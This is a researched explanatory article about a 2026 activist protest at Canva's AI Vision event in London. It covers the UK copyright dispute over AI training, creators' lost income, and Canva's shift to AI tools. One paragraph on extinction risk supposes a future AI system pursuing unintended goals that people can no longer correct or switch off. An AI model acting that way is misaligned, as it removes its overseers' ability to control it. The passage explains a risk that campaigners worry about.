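# The Pull the Plug protest at Canva's AI Vision event in London, September 2026

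## What happened at Canva's London event in September 2026

In September 2026, activists from the British campaign group Pull the Plug disrupted AI Vision, an event about artificial intelligence (AI) and creative work that the design-software company Canva held in London. They objected to the exploitation of creative workers, whose pictures, writing and recordings AI companies use to build their products, and to the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

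Almost nothing else about the disruption is on record. No activist, guest, reporter or picture agency appears to have published an account of how many activists took part, how they got in, which session they interrupted, what they said or showed, how the audience, security staff and Canva responded, or how it ended. Pull The Plug's home page, *Let People Control AI*, did not mention Canva at the start of December 2026. There is more material on the event, nearly all of it from Canva, a partner company and people who spoke at or attended one of the editions.

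Canva is an Australian company whose software lets people without design training make things like posters, slides and social-media posts. It had more than 265 million users in April 2026, according to *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* (Gordon, 2026). At the time, it was adding AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task of several steps from a request in ordinary language.

Pull the Plug is much smaller and newer. Harry Atkinson founded it in late 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on an AI protest in London. On its *About Us* page, the group calls itself non-violent and "not against tech", and asks the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make decisions that bind the government.

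### The date and the venue

AI Vision most likely took place on Tuesday 15 September. The best evidence is a lunch invitation from Superside, a design-services company that had just become a Canva partner. Superside invited guests to a restaurant in Canary Wharf at noon that day and promised they would have time to eat, talk and "still make it into AI Vision without rushing", which only makes sense if the event began that afternoon or evening.

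Katy Cowan, a speaker at the event who writes for the design magazine Creative Boom, announced on her website that she would appear at Magazine London in September. The hall is on the Greenwich Peninsula, one Underground stop from Canary Wharf, which is consistent with the lunch. Her announcement, *AI Vision by Canva*, gives no day of the month, but her calendar lists the event directly after an entry for 12 September. She expected "a day of bold discussions", and if AI Vision lasted one day, the protest took place on that day.

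Canva launched ProSuite, a set of tools for professional designers, on 15 September, as Cowan (2026) reported that day in *Canva launches ProSuite bringing Affinity, Cavalry, Flourish and Leonardo together*. This is further, though weaker, evidence that AI Vision took place on that date. A company has good reason to announce new design tools on a day when it has a hall full of designers, but the timing could be a coincidence. Superside and Cowan also both wrote about AI Vision in advance, so their articles are evidence of what Canva planned and would not reflect a late change of date or hall.

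According to Cowan, Canva began with customers such as small businesses, schools and charities that could not afford to hire a professional designer. ProSuite, which included an AI image generator, was its biggest attempt so far to win over the professionals themselves. Activists protested at Canva's event on behalf of creative workers in the same month as the ProSuite launch, but it is unclear whether they knew about it.

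### What AI Vision was for

Before London, Canva held AI Vision events in Sydney in 2025 and New York in 2026. In *Inside AI Vision NYC*, an article on the New York evening, Canva said that over a thousand people had attended in Sydney, and described the aim as getting "builders, founders, academics and enterprise leaders" into one room to talk honestly about AI. The Sydney event sold out, according to Capital Brief's *Canva's Cameron Adams stakes his claim to be Australia's chief AI enthusiast*. Adams, a co-founder of Canva and its chief product officer, interviewed Oliver Jay of OpenAI there.

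Cowan promised that the London event would have panels, interactive installations, AI demonstrations and a roundtable that she would host. Places were limited. She did not name any of the other speakers.

The audience seems to have been mainly people who decide, or help to decide, how an organisation uses AI. Superside addressed its lunch invitation to the person who has to turn the leadership's hopes for AI into something that works. At least two marketing staff from the marketing agency FIRST attended the New York event and commented on it for the agency's write-up. Some working designers surely came too, but Canva and its partners did not have freelance illustrators worried about losing commissions in mind as guests. Anyone who wanted to reach buyers of creative AI tools would have found many of them in the hall.

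No detailed programme survives for the London event, so the New York event, which had eight sessions, is the best guide to what such an evening contains. Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney opened there by warning that people who hand their thinking over to AI show less brain activity, and that the effect lasts after they stop using the tools. She also passed on a remark from the head of a global creative agency that its senior people were getting sharper with AI while its junior team was getting worse. This is one manager's impression, reported second-hand, but if juniors stop learning the craft, the trade will eventually run out of experienced people.

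Other speakers saw AI mainly as an opportunity for creative people. Alejandro Matamala Ortiz of Runway, which makes AI video tools, said his team had started by asking what would happen if anyone in the world could become a filmmaker. Lyle Stevens of the marketing company Later spoke about the growing number of people who earn money by posting online. FIRST's *Key Insights from Canva’s AI Vision Event in NYC* includes a projection that more than a billion people could be making money from their passions by the end of the decade. It also includes the example of Granny Spills, an entirely AI-generated social media personality that reached 1.9 million followers in under a year. An illustrator could see that example quite differently from a marketing manager. In Sydney, Adams had denied that AI hampers creativity at all.

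In their accounts of the New York event, neither Canva nor FIRST mentions extinction, or any discussion of whether AI companies should ask artists before using their work or pay them for it. Both had reasons to write favourably, Canva as the host and FIRST as a guest from the trade, so they may have left out awkward exchanges. Still, the closing talk suggests how far the views on stage were from the activists' second complaint, about extinction. The technology analyst Benedict Evans compared AI to the automatic lift, which people once found remarkable and now use without a thought. Evans considers AI as large a shift as the one from PCs to smartphones. On his view, AI is a very important but ordinary technology that people will absorb and stop noticing, whereas people who fear extinction think it is a different kind of thing.

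### The first complaint: how a picture becomes training data

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from a large number of existing works, called its training data.

Suppose an illustrator paints a fox in the snow and puts the picture on her portfolio site, with a short caption, for clients to find. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies material from them, records the image and the caption. Somebody adds the pair to a collection of many millions, and an AI developer downloads the collection and trains a model on it.

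To train one common kind of image generator, software adds random specks to the picture of the fox until it is partly or wholly hidden. The model then estimates which specks the software added, using the caption as a clue. Its first estimates are bad, but after each one the software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve the next. It repeats this over the whole collection. After training, the model can start with only specks and a typed request, such as one for a fox in the snow, and remove the specks step by step until a new picture appears.

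No one technically needs to contact the illustrator during this process, and she may never learn that her picture was in the collection. The finished model is a very long list of numbers and does not contain her painting as a file that someone could open, which is one reason developers and artists disagree about what has happened to it. But learning from a work can come very close to copying it. Some models have produced material nearly identical to a copyrighted original, according to the international news site Global Voices (2026).

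Whether the scraping is legal depends on the country, how the developer obtained the work and what the model does with it, so Global Voices' description of it as illegal is too simple as a general statement. Pull The Plug more bluntly describes the making of large language models, generative AI that produces text, as "theft of copyright".

The word "exploitation" covers more than the copying. The illustrator also objects that the model can then compete with her. A client who would have paid for a fox illustration can type a request instead, and the result draws on her work and that of thousands of other artists who received nothing for it. Voice actors similarly described AI copies of their voices made without their knowledge, and local journalists found their reports plagiarised on AI-generated news sites. A copyright licence would deal with some of this, but it would not by itself bring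 back the commissions. An artist paid once for training data could still lose a living to the model.

### The second complaint: extinction

Extinction risk here means the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The worry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and especially about future ones. In the feared scenario, a developer builds a system that is better than people at planning, persuasion and technical work. The system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. An image generator does not pose this danger, even if it harms illustrators.

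People disagree sharply about how likely any of this is and how soon it might happen. PauseAI (2026), reporting on a London march that February, quoted a speaker who claimed a scientific consensus that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than humans, "could have catastrophic consequences". The claimed consensus is only that catastrophe is possible. Some campaigners go much further. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold, told the magazine Huck that AI might cause extinction within two years.

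Two of the handful of frontier developers whose systems people like Rehman fear had speakers at earlier AI Vision events, which may explain why the activists chose an event run by a design software company. Jay spoke in Sydney, and Ashley Kramer of OpenAI and Jenny Wen of Anthropic spoke in New York. An activist could reasonably see the series as a place where frontier companies meet their business customers. This is a guess, and the activists may have had a simpler reason, such as wanting a London event with AI in its name and a large audience.

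The extinction complaint is also the more surprising of the two coming from Pull the Plug. The group's *About Us* describes AI's impact on "our industries, our communities, and our environment", and its home page adds misinformation, surveillance and data centres. The first complaint fits these concerns, but neither page mentions extinction. Pull the Plug had already worked with PauseAI, which campaigns on that danger, to organise the February march. By the autumn the two complaints were familiar enough together for a magazine feature. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published on 29 October, opens with Rehman's fear of extinction and moves within a few paragraphs to artists and writers whose work AI companies had taken without permission.

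## The dispute between creative workers and AI companies, 2022 to 2026

The dispute over creative work that activists brought to AI Vision began four years earlier, after Stability AI, a London company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Illustrators and photographers soon wanted to know whose pictures it had been trained on and who had agreed to this. Britain has since had a government consultation, a fight in the House of Lords and a High Court trial over the issue, but Parliament has not changed what an AI developer may copy.

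People who speak of exploitation usually mean that AI companies copy works for training without consent, that they do not pay the creators, and that the resulting tools compete with them for commissions. These are separate complaints. Licences would settle the first two but would not bring back lost commissions, and a company might copy a hobbyist's drawings without consent and without reducing her income.

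The complaints about copying, payment and competition also need different evidence. To prove copying, an illustrator has to find out what a developer put into its training data, which usually only the developer knows. The evidence on payment is in licence contracts and in how much of the money reaches individual artists. Harm from competition is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what the illustrator would have earned if image generators did not exist. Researchers can only estimate that, for instance by comparing illustration with similar work that AI does badly.

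### The opt-out plan and the campaign against it

Under British copyright law, anyone who wants to copy a work generally needs a licence from the rights holder. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the exceptions closest to AI training are narrow, with one covering temporary copies and another covering data mining for non-commercial research.

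Some other places are more permissive. Japan and Singapore have text and data mining exceptions, which let others copy works for computer analysis, such as AI training, without permission. The EU has a general exception that lets a developer with lawful access to a work use it unless the owner objects. For works online, the owner has to object in a form that software can read.

In December 2024 the British government proposed something similar. It consulted on four options until 25 February 2025 and said it preferred the exception with an opt-out. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the results for people who answered through the online survey.

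| Option | What it would mean for AI training | Support in the online survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The law stays as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Developers need a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Developers may copy works without permission | 0.5% |
| 3 | Developers may copy works unless the owner objects | 3% |

The remaining 1.5% stated no preference. Anyone could respond to the consultation, so it did not measure public opinion the way a poll would. Most respondents came from the creative industries, and more than 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses followed a template that an organisation had handed out. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred option 2 or 3, but only about 300 people in the online survey backed the government's own plan. Some in the AI and research sectors also disliked the plan because they thought it was stricter than the rules abroad and so unlikely to attract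 AI development to Britain.

The creative industries had two main objections. They argued that an exception would lower the value of their work, since developers would have no reason to pay for what they could take for free, and that an opt-out would not work in practice. The illustrator with the fox in the snow can put a notice to crawlers on her own site, but not on the bookshop page that shows the cover she painted or on the blog of a reader who photographed it. Under the existing rule a developer has to find her and ask, whereas option 3 would have required her to find and mark every copy of her picture.

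Elton John and Paul McCartney became the plan's best-known critics, and many well-known authors also protested, Dame Caroline Dinenage recalled in an interview with ALCS (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026). Dinenage, a Conservative MP, chairs the House of Commons committee that covers culture and media.

In Parliament, the dispute was over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government had introduced before the consultation began. Peers tried to amend it to require AI companies to be open about their training. One version, amendment 49B, would have made the companies publish detailed information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill requiring inquiry into use of copyright works* (2025). The government refused these amendments and offered reports instead, according to Northridge Law's guide to the resulting Act. The Lords gave way on 11 June 2025, and the bill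 became law eight days later.

The Act therefore put duties on ministers and none on developers. Section 135 required an assessment of each option's economic impact on copyright owners and AI developers, including individuals and small firms. Section 136 required a report with proposals on transparency, licensing, enforcement and technical controls. Both were due within nine months, and section 137 required a progress statement after six.

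### What the government dropped and what it left undone

Shortly before the deadline, a House of Lords committee advised against the opt-out. On 6 March 2026 it called changes that could undermine the creative industries a "poor bet", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote in its summary of the proposals that the committee wanted ministers to rule out the exception and legally require developers to disclose their training data.

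Ministers accepted part of this. On 18 March the technology department told Parliament that it "no longer has a preferred option" (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026). In its report, the government attributed the change to strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and foreign law. Officials could not say with confidence whether looser copyright would bring much AI investment to Britain, or how much the country would gain from it.

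In October an IBTimes UK headline, *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), linked the retreat to McCartney and John. Their fame helped keep the issue in the news, but the consultation and the Lords had given ministers other reasons to retreat. The artists also won less than the headline suggests. The government dropped option 3 as its preference without ruling it out for good. It did not adopt option 1, which 88% of the online respondents wanted, or require developers to disclose anything.

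What it promised was more work in four areas:

- a consultation in the summer on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or face
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn
- a review of the ways creators can control their works online, including what developers reveal about their training data
- a working group on independent creators and small creative organisations

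The government confirmed in its reply to the Lords committee on 15 May that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026). Ministers then reorganised their departments, and on 13 October Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister that it was unclear who was now in charge of AI and copyright. She asked for answers by 30 October on when the overdue summer consultation would start and whether the autumn report was still coming (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

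The legal position is much as it was in 2024. A commercial developer that copies works in Britain to train a model generally needs permission, but an illustrator has no general right to find out whether the developer copied her work.

The children's book illustrators Chris Haughton, Simona Ciraolo, Ged Adamson, Benji Davies and Momoko Abe took up this last point in 2026 through the campaign they run, We Are Better Than This. They released a video voiced by the actor Miriam Margolyes, raised donations for printing and running costs, and accused the government of protecting "Big Tech instead of the people". They also sent supporters to *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition in which Edward Phelan asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own.

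The petition opened on 29 April and passed 10,000 signatures by 12 August, which obliged the government to answer. It had 10,463 in late August and needed 100,000 by 29 October to be considered for a debate. The government answered on 27 August that it would consider a disclosure duty as part of the review it had announced in March, and that any duty would have to be "workable and proportionate".

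### Getty Images v Stability AI

Creators and developers had hoped that a court would settle the question of consent before politicians did. Getty Images, one of the world's largest image libraries, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission (Emily Gould, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, 2026). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court on 4 November 2025, and Getty lost almost entirely.

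Getty's main claim was that Stability had copied its pictures during training. However, UK copyright law applies only to copying in the UK. Getty dropped the claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place there, as Tobitt (2025) reported for the trade paper Press Gazette. The judge therefore never decided whether training on copyright works without a licence is unlawful. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) argues that, in practice, AI companies can train abroad and stay out of reach of UK copyright law.

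Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement. This part of the law was made for cases like pirated discs. Somebody who imports them can infringe copyright even if they were made abroad, provided that the importer knows or has reason to believe they are pirated. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an import because people in Britain could download the model. According to Popple and Acton (2026), Getty had to show that the model was an "article", that it was an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures, and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

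The claim failed because the judge decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. The law firm DWF (2025) quotes the judge's finding that it "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works". Unlike a pirated disc, which contains the film, the model is made up of numbers that contain none of Getty's pictures. As another law firm, Sidley, summarises the reasoning, using infringing copies to make something does not make the result an infringing copy. Getty won only a limited point on trade marks, about images with its watermarks that older versions of the software had produced.

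In December 2025 the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. On this reading, it could be enough that Stability would have infringed copyright by making the model in Britain. The judge rejected this argument, but she wrote in her decision on permission, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, that it was a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" and that no court had considered it before.

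The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. If Getty wins, a developer could no longer avoid British law by training a model abroad and then offering it for download in Britain. A win might not affect a company that keeps its model on foreign servers and sends only the pictures to British users. It also would not decide whether the training itself was lawful, because Getty dropped that claim.

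### Whether learning is copying

AI companies answer the complaint about consent by saying that their models learn from works and do not copy them. This argument has some merit, because copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea and leaves facts, methods and ideas free for others to use. A student who looks at a thousand paintings of foxes and then paints her own has not infringed copyright. The High Court's finding supports the companies, but only with regard to the finished model.

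The complaint, though, is mostly about the copying that happens before training. The developer has to download the picture of the fox, and may then resize it, clean up its caption and convert it into a compressed form. The student in the gallery does none of this. A court could accept that the finished model is not a copy and still hold that the developer needed permission to make those files.

The near-copies that some models produce are a separate legal risk. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026, in a case about news articles, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its chatbot Gemini gives answers that infringe copyright. The court does not have to follow its adviser.

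In the United States, developers concede more of the copying and argue that it is fair use, a defence that British law does not have. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. The last factor makes the complaint about lost commissions relevant to whether developers needed consent, because copying is harder to defend when it produces a substitute for the original. More than 70 AI copyright cases had reportedly begun in American courts by March 2026, most of them about fair use.

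One of the clearest rulings so far went against a developer. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a decision that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The ruling means that training can be infringement, at least when the product does the same job as the source. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

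### Who gets paid

On payment, the companies reply that they increasingly buy licences. The UK government agrees that the licensing market is growing, but says it cannot properly judge the effects because the parties publish so little about their deals.

In June 2026, seven months after losing to Stability, Getty announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. Gould asks what the deal means for the fair treatment of artists and describes it as a display agreement, which suggests that OpenAI is paying to show Getty's pictures to its users, not to train on them. Counting display deals together with training deals would make payment for training look more common than it is.

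Licensing also favours owners of large collections. One contract with Getty covers millions of pictures, while the legal fees for a contract with an illustrator who has 300 would exceed what the pictures are worth to a developer. An agency or publisher that holds the rights can sell a licence without asking each artist, who then gets a small payment without having consented in any ordinary sense. Some respondents to the consultation asked for fairer results for individuals and small firms, and the government responded with its working group.

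One way around this is collective licensing, in which a single body licenses work on behalf of many creators and shares out the money. In December 2025, an Indian government department proposed a compulsory version that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access, for a fee. This would address the complaint about payment but not the one about consent, because artists could not refuse.

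Under any scheme, artists are in a weak bargaining position as long as they cannot tell who has used their work. After the trial, BusinessCloud reported, Getty complained that even a company of its size struggles to protect its pictures without transparency rules. Getty said it had spent "millions of pounds" pursuing one AI developer, which a freelance illustrator could not realistically do.

### What happened to work and income

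The complaint about competition has produced the most alarming figures. Many of the British figures come from *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Gen AI*, which five organisations published in January 2026: the actors' union Equity, the Society of Authors, and the professional bodies for illustrators, photographers and musicians. Together they represent over 80,000 people, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. In *Brave New World?* (2026), the MP Valerie Vaz, who attended the launch in Parliament, names Rachel Drury as the report's author.

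Drury compiled data that the organisations already had rather than running a new survey, The Stage (2026) reported. The evidence comes from more than 10,000 creators, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. The surveys covered different professions, so their results do not give a single figure for creative workers.

MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) reports that a third of illustrators had lost commissions to AI, that musicians said their incomes had fallen by half, and that 99% of creators said companies had scraped their work without permission. The 99% figure measures what creators believe, since few of them can have seen the training data. They may well be right, because developers have collected billions of items from the web. The IFOW, a research institute on the future of work, more carefully reports that most creatives believe someone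 has used their work for training.

The Association of Photographers published newer figures the same week. Its press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), reports that members were losing an average of £35,000 a year and licensing 65% fewer commissioned images. It also gives income as "down by 142%", which is impossible, because income cannot fall by more than 100%. Perhaps the average loss had grown by 142% since the survey a year before. That would put the earlier loss at about £14,500, which is plausible. The press release does not give the number of photographers who responded. The association has 3,000 members, including students, assistants and businesses.

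The respondents to all of these surveys chose whether to take part, and a photographer who has lost work to an image generator has more reason to respond than one who has not. The organisations were also campaigning on the subject, and their members knew it.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose one member in eight answers a survey, about the ratio of 10,000 creators to 80,000 members, and a third of those who answer have lost work to AI. If the members who didn't answer are just like those who did, a third of the whole membership has lost work. If none of them has lost any, the share is about 4%. The true share is probably somewhere between, but it can't be determined from the survey alone.

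Respondents also have to guess why they lost work, because clients who stop calling seldom explain. A client may have bought an AI subscription, cut her budget or found a cheaper illustrator. One photographer told the association that turnover was down more than 60% in a year, and added that it was "hard to quantify fully".

Still, the surveys show that the harm exists and affects more than a few people. A third of the illustrators who replied reported it, and many will have known the cause, because the client told them or because a generated picture appeared where theirs used to be. The surveys cannot give a reliable percentage for a whole profession or show how much of a fall in income AI caused.

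Records from freelance marketplaces and payrolls are better suited to those questions. They cover people who would never answer a survey about AI, and they let researchers compare jobs before and after a new tool came out, or compare illustration with work the tool cannot do. But marketplaces record small online jobs better than book contracts negotiated by agents, and payrolls leave out freelancers, who do much of the work in illustration and photography.

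Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that Goldman Sachs sees AI hurting employment in graphic design and marketing. Goldman Sachs has no part in the copyright campaign, and its view points in the same direction as the British organisations' findings. However, it concerns the American job market and cannot be used to measure how much British illustrators have lost.

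The creative industries as a whole contribute £146 billion to the economy and are growing two and a half times as fast as the rest of it, according to the UK Parliament record of the March statement. These figures are hard to reconcile with talk of a collapse, but they do not refute the illustrators' claims, because the official category includes software and video games and can grow while people who draw for a living earn less.

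### More pictures for more people

AI companies do not usually deny that creative workers will lose some commissions, but they argue that the tools let people make more and let many more people make things. At AI Vision in New York, for example, the speaker from Runway imagined a world in which anyone could become a filmmaker.

Many people who use AI image tools would not otherwise have hired an illustrator. When a primary school uses one to make a poster for its summer fair, for example, nobody loses a commission. The number of generated pictures is therefore a poor measure of lost work. But publishers and advertising agencies that used to pay for illustrations can use the same tools, and the money they save is income that illustrators lose. The Stage reported that Paul Fleming, Equity's general secretary, called it "particularly galling" that AI outputs compete with the people whose work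 or likeness they draw on.

Higher output is a more doubtful benefit for the illustrators themselves. If an AI tool lets an illustrator finish a book in half the time, she gains as long as publishers want more books or pay the same for each. If they want the same number of books and expect a lower price, half of the illustrators could do all the work. The outcome will vary between trades. The 65% drop in licensed images that the photographers reported is a bad sign for their trade, though there are doubts about who answered the survey.

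Wider access also does not depend on free training data, since a company could pay for licences and charge more for the same tool. The companies' best argument is the practical one that they would need billions of licences, and that a country requiring them might only drive the training elsewhere. Many developers have trained without licences and cited American fair use, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. These difficulties explain why Britain would struggle to enforce payment on its own, but they don't give the illustrator a reason to think the companies owe her nothing.

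## How Canva became an AI company

Melanie Perkins, Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams founded Canva in 2012 and launched its software a year later. Professional design software was expensive and hard to learn at the time, and Canva offered a much simpler tool that ran in a web browser. A café owner could pick a poster template and add her own words and pictures. Designers outside the company make many of these templates and get a share of the revenue, as Duncan Clark, who runs Canva's European business, explains in City AM's *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate*. The café owner had less need to hire a designer, but the designer who made the template could still earn something from her poster.

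Generative AI weakens this arrangement, because it can make a poster without using anybody's template. Adams told the newsletter The Rundown AI in 2026 that Canva's newest system is "not re-assembling templates" and generates new elements instead.

### From Magic Write to Canva AI 2.0

Canva released its first generative tool, the text generator Magic Write, in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Goldman's *Canva plans to acquire an AI startup criticized for generating deepfake porn* (2024). At first the company avoided the term "AI" in its advertising and preferred "magic", Gordon recalled. In October 2023 it gathered its AI tools under the name Magic Studio. A year later it raised prices. Fortune (2024) reported that some American customers on its Teams plan faced an increase from about $120 to $500 a year, which Canva attributed largely to the new AI features.

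In 2024 Canva also acquired Affinity, a British maker of software for professional designers, and announced that it would buy Leonardo.AI, an Australian image generator with more than 19 million users. Leonardo gave Canva its own image models, but it had a poor reputation because people had used it to make pornographic fakes of real people. Adams told Goldman that Leonardo had since tightened its systems.

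In April 2026, Canva presented Canva AI 2.0, which users operate mainly by describing what they want. Obrecht, the chief operating officer, described the earlier version as "a design platform with AI services built on top" and said the company had rebuilt the whole platform for the new one. In July, Adams went further, describing Canva as an AI company that happens to do design, according to The News International's *We're now an AI company, not a design one, says Canva cofounder* (2026).

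Canva had 265 million monthly users in April 2026, of whom more than 31 million paid, according to BusinessWorld's *Canva AI 2.0 brings agentic, automation features* (2026). Its annualised revenue had reached $4 billion, including $500 million from business customers. Its last known valuation is $42 billion, from a sale of employees' shares in August 2025. Obrecht said in April 2026 that the shares were still trading at around that level, and Canva was aiming to go public in 2027, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Canva’s productivity push is starting to gain traction*.

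Canva's September update was aimed at a different audience, professional designers. Two days after the company launched ProSuite, its set of tools for them, Coggan (2026) reported in *Massive Canva update aims to "automate the tedious, keep the craft"* that Canva had added more than 100 features. The slogan in that headline is the company's answer to designers who fear that AI will take over their work.

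### One request, from prompt to campaign

A marketing manager launching an elderflower soda in June might type in what she is selling, who should buy it and what mood she wants, then ask for a poster, some social-media posts and an email.

A language model first interprets her request, and Canva AI shows her its plan for the design. The software then chooses tools for the parts of the job, a process Canva calls agentic orchestration. It might use an image generator for the bottle and a text generator for the slogan.

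Canva AI then lays out the poster as individual objects, according to Gilbane (2026), so the manager can move the bottle or delete the slogan without changing the rest. Many other image generators produce one flat picture, so changing a single word can mean generating everything again. If her company has stored its colours, fonts and logo in Canva, the software applies them. It also keeps a record of how she worked on earlier projects.

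She then asks for changes. Adams said users often give subjective instructions, such as "something a bit warmer". She can have the software replace only the picture, adapt the poster to other sizes, and translate it for other countries. Then she can schedule the posts. Obrecht told Gordon, "It can help you complete your whole job," and gave the example of a system that searches the web for technology news overnight, then writes and schedules posts about it.

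The company might once have paid people for almost all of this work. A designer would have turned the brief into an idea and laid out the poster, an illustrator or photographer would have made the picture, and a copywriter would have written the slogan. Someone, often a junior, would then have spent days adapting the poster to a dozen sizes and languages. The manager still decides what to sell and which version is good enough.

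A tiny business might never have hired any of these people, but larger companies do hire them. The research firm Forrester advises larger companies on buying products like Canva. Its *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work* (2026) lists as an advantage that employees can make good first drafts "without waiting on content or creative professionals". Salesforce, a large software company, has said that Canva helped it cut the cost of each design by 66%, according to City AM. That figure is for Canva as a whole and predates Canva AI 2.0, but some of the money a large company saves on design would otherwise have gone to designers.

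### Canva's models and its suppliers' models

Canva's most distinctive model, the Canva Design Model, handles layout. Adams said the company trained it on "millions of designs" and on the sequence of edits people made to produce them. Canva also damages designs on purpose. Its software might, for instance, move the slogan on a finished poster over the bottle. Because Canva knows what it broke, it can train a model to recognise such errors and score how bad they are. The model can then look for similar mistakes in the elderflower poster. The pictures come from technology Canva acquired with Leonardo.

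Canva relies partly on other companies' models. OpenAI's technology powered Magic Write in 2024, according to BCcampus' *Canva Magic Studio* (2024), a presentation for teachers in British Columbia. Too Long Didn't Read's *Privacy Policy* (2026) shows that Canva's August 2026 privacy policy still listed OpenAI among the providers that process students' data, with "Canva AI products" as the purpose. Affinity uses Anthropic's Claude to automate manual tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI creative workflows in focus for Canva* (2026). Canva does not appear to publish which model it uses for each step, so the drinks company's manager would not know whose model generated her slogan.

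Canva has a strong financial reason to use its own models. "We have to own our models," Obrecht said in April, explaining that the company could not keep paying for so many users with investors' money. Canva says its own AI services are 30 times cheaper than comparable frontier models.

### Why Canva slowed its AI rollout

Ordinary software costs almost nothing to run for one more user, but every AI request uses computing power, and nearly nine in ten Canva users pay nothing. By August 2026, Canva had slowed the rollout of its AI features and cut its forecast for revenue growth from 30% to 20%. In *AI was supposed to power Canva's next act*, Perkins, the chief executive, told Osmonbekov (2026) that demand had far exceeded expectations and that the company "needed to reduce the cost of completing an AI task" before a broad rollout. She said Canva had reduced this cost by nearly 90% since April.

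Adams discussed the slowdown in the design magazine Creative Bloq on 17 September, two days after the likely date of the London event. He advised other brands to look beyond the biggest AI models, according to *Why Canva hit the brakes on its huge AI rollout* (John, 2026). Given Perkins's explanation, he most likely meant that a company with hundreds of millions of users can't afford to send every small request to the largest and most expensive model, and that a cheaper one built for design is often good enough. Canva had three such "frugal" models by then, according to Infinity Compliance's *Canva’s Cameron Adams*. Adams had also told The Rundown AI that most people "genuinely don't care" which model they are using.

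Canva slowed down so that it could later offer the tools to more people, and Perkins did not mention artists or the dangers of AI in her explanation. The slowdown was therefore not a concession to people like the activists at AI Vision. In November Canva cut 22% of its workforce (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*) and announced a way to turn most generative AI off (Washenko, 2026, *Canva will let users switch off most generative AI*).

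### What users agree to

Canva needs its users' designs to build these models. In the talk *Enterprise-Scale Privacy for AI*, Canva's head of privacy engineering called data from its community "essential to building a better product" (Ward, 2025). He also described a system Canva had built to apply each user's choice about AI training across its more than 100 models. This gives users more control than an illustrator has when a developer's crawler takes her fox picture from her own website.

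Sources disagree on whether Canva trains AI on its users' content by default. Affinity told customers in a 2024 email that Canva "does not train AI features on its users' content without permission" and that users are "opted out by default". Two outside guides, BAA Atlas' *Does Canva (Magic Studio) train on your data?* and Terms.Law's *What Canva AI's Terms Actually Say*, report that free and Pro users are opted in by default. BAA Atlas adds that Canva never trains on designs from business and education accounts.

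The photography site The Phoblographer found that Canva has separate settings for general usage and for content, which may explain some of the confusion. General usage includes which buttons people press. That setting stays on "unless you turn this off", according to *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features*, a University of Edinburgh OER Service guide for staff who make free teaching materials. If the content setting is off by default, Affinity's assurance was correct and the guides mixed up the two settings. But BAA Atlas reports that both settings are on. In its August 2026 privacy policy, Canva wrote only that users can "manage" their preferences on AI training, without stating the defaults.

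It is also unclear whether Canva counts an illustrator's record of edits as usage or as content. The record shows what she tried, what she rejected and in which order, and these choices are a large part of her skill. Adams considers such records valuable because finished pictures don't show these choices.

People who test new features have less control. Canva's *Beta Services Terms*, which cover trial versions of products including its AI assistant, allow the company to train its models on whatever testers type or upload. Testers accept that the AI settings in their accounts "do not apply" to this material. They keep ownership of their work but give Canva a permanent, unpaid licence to train on it, which they cannot withdraw. An illustrator who had switched off AI training could therefore still permit it by accepting the terms of a trial.

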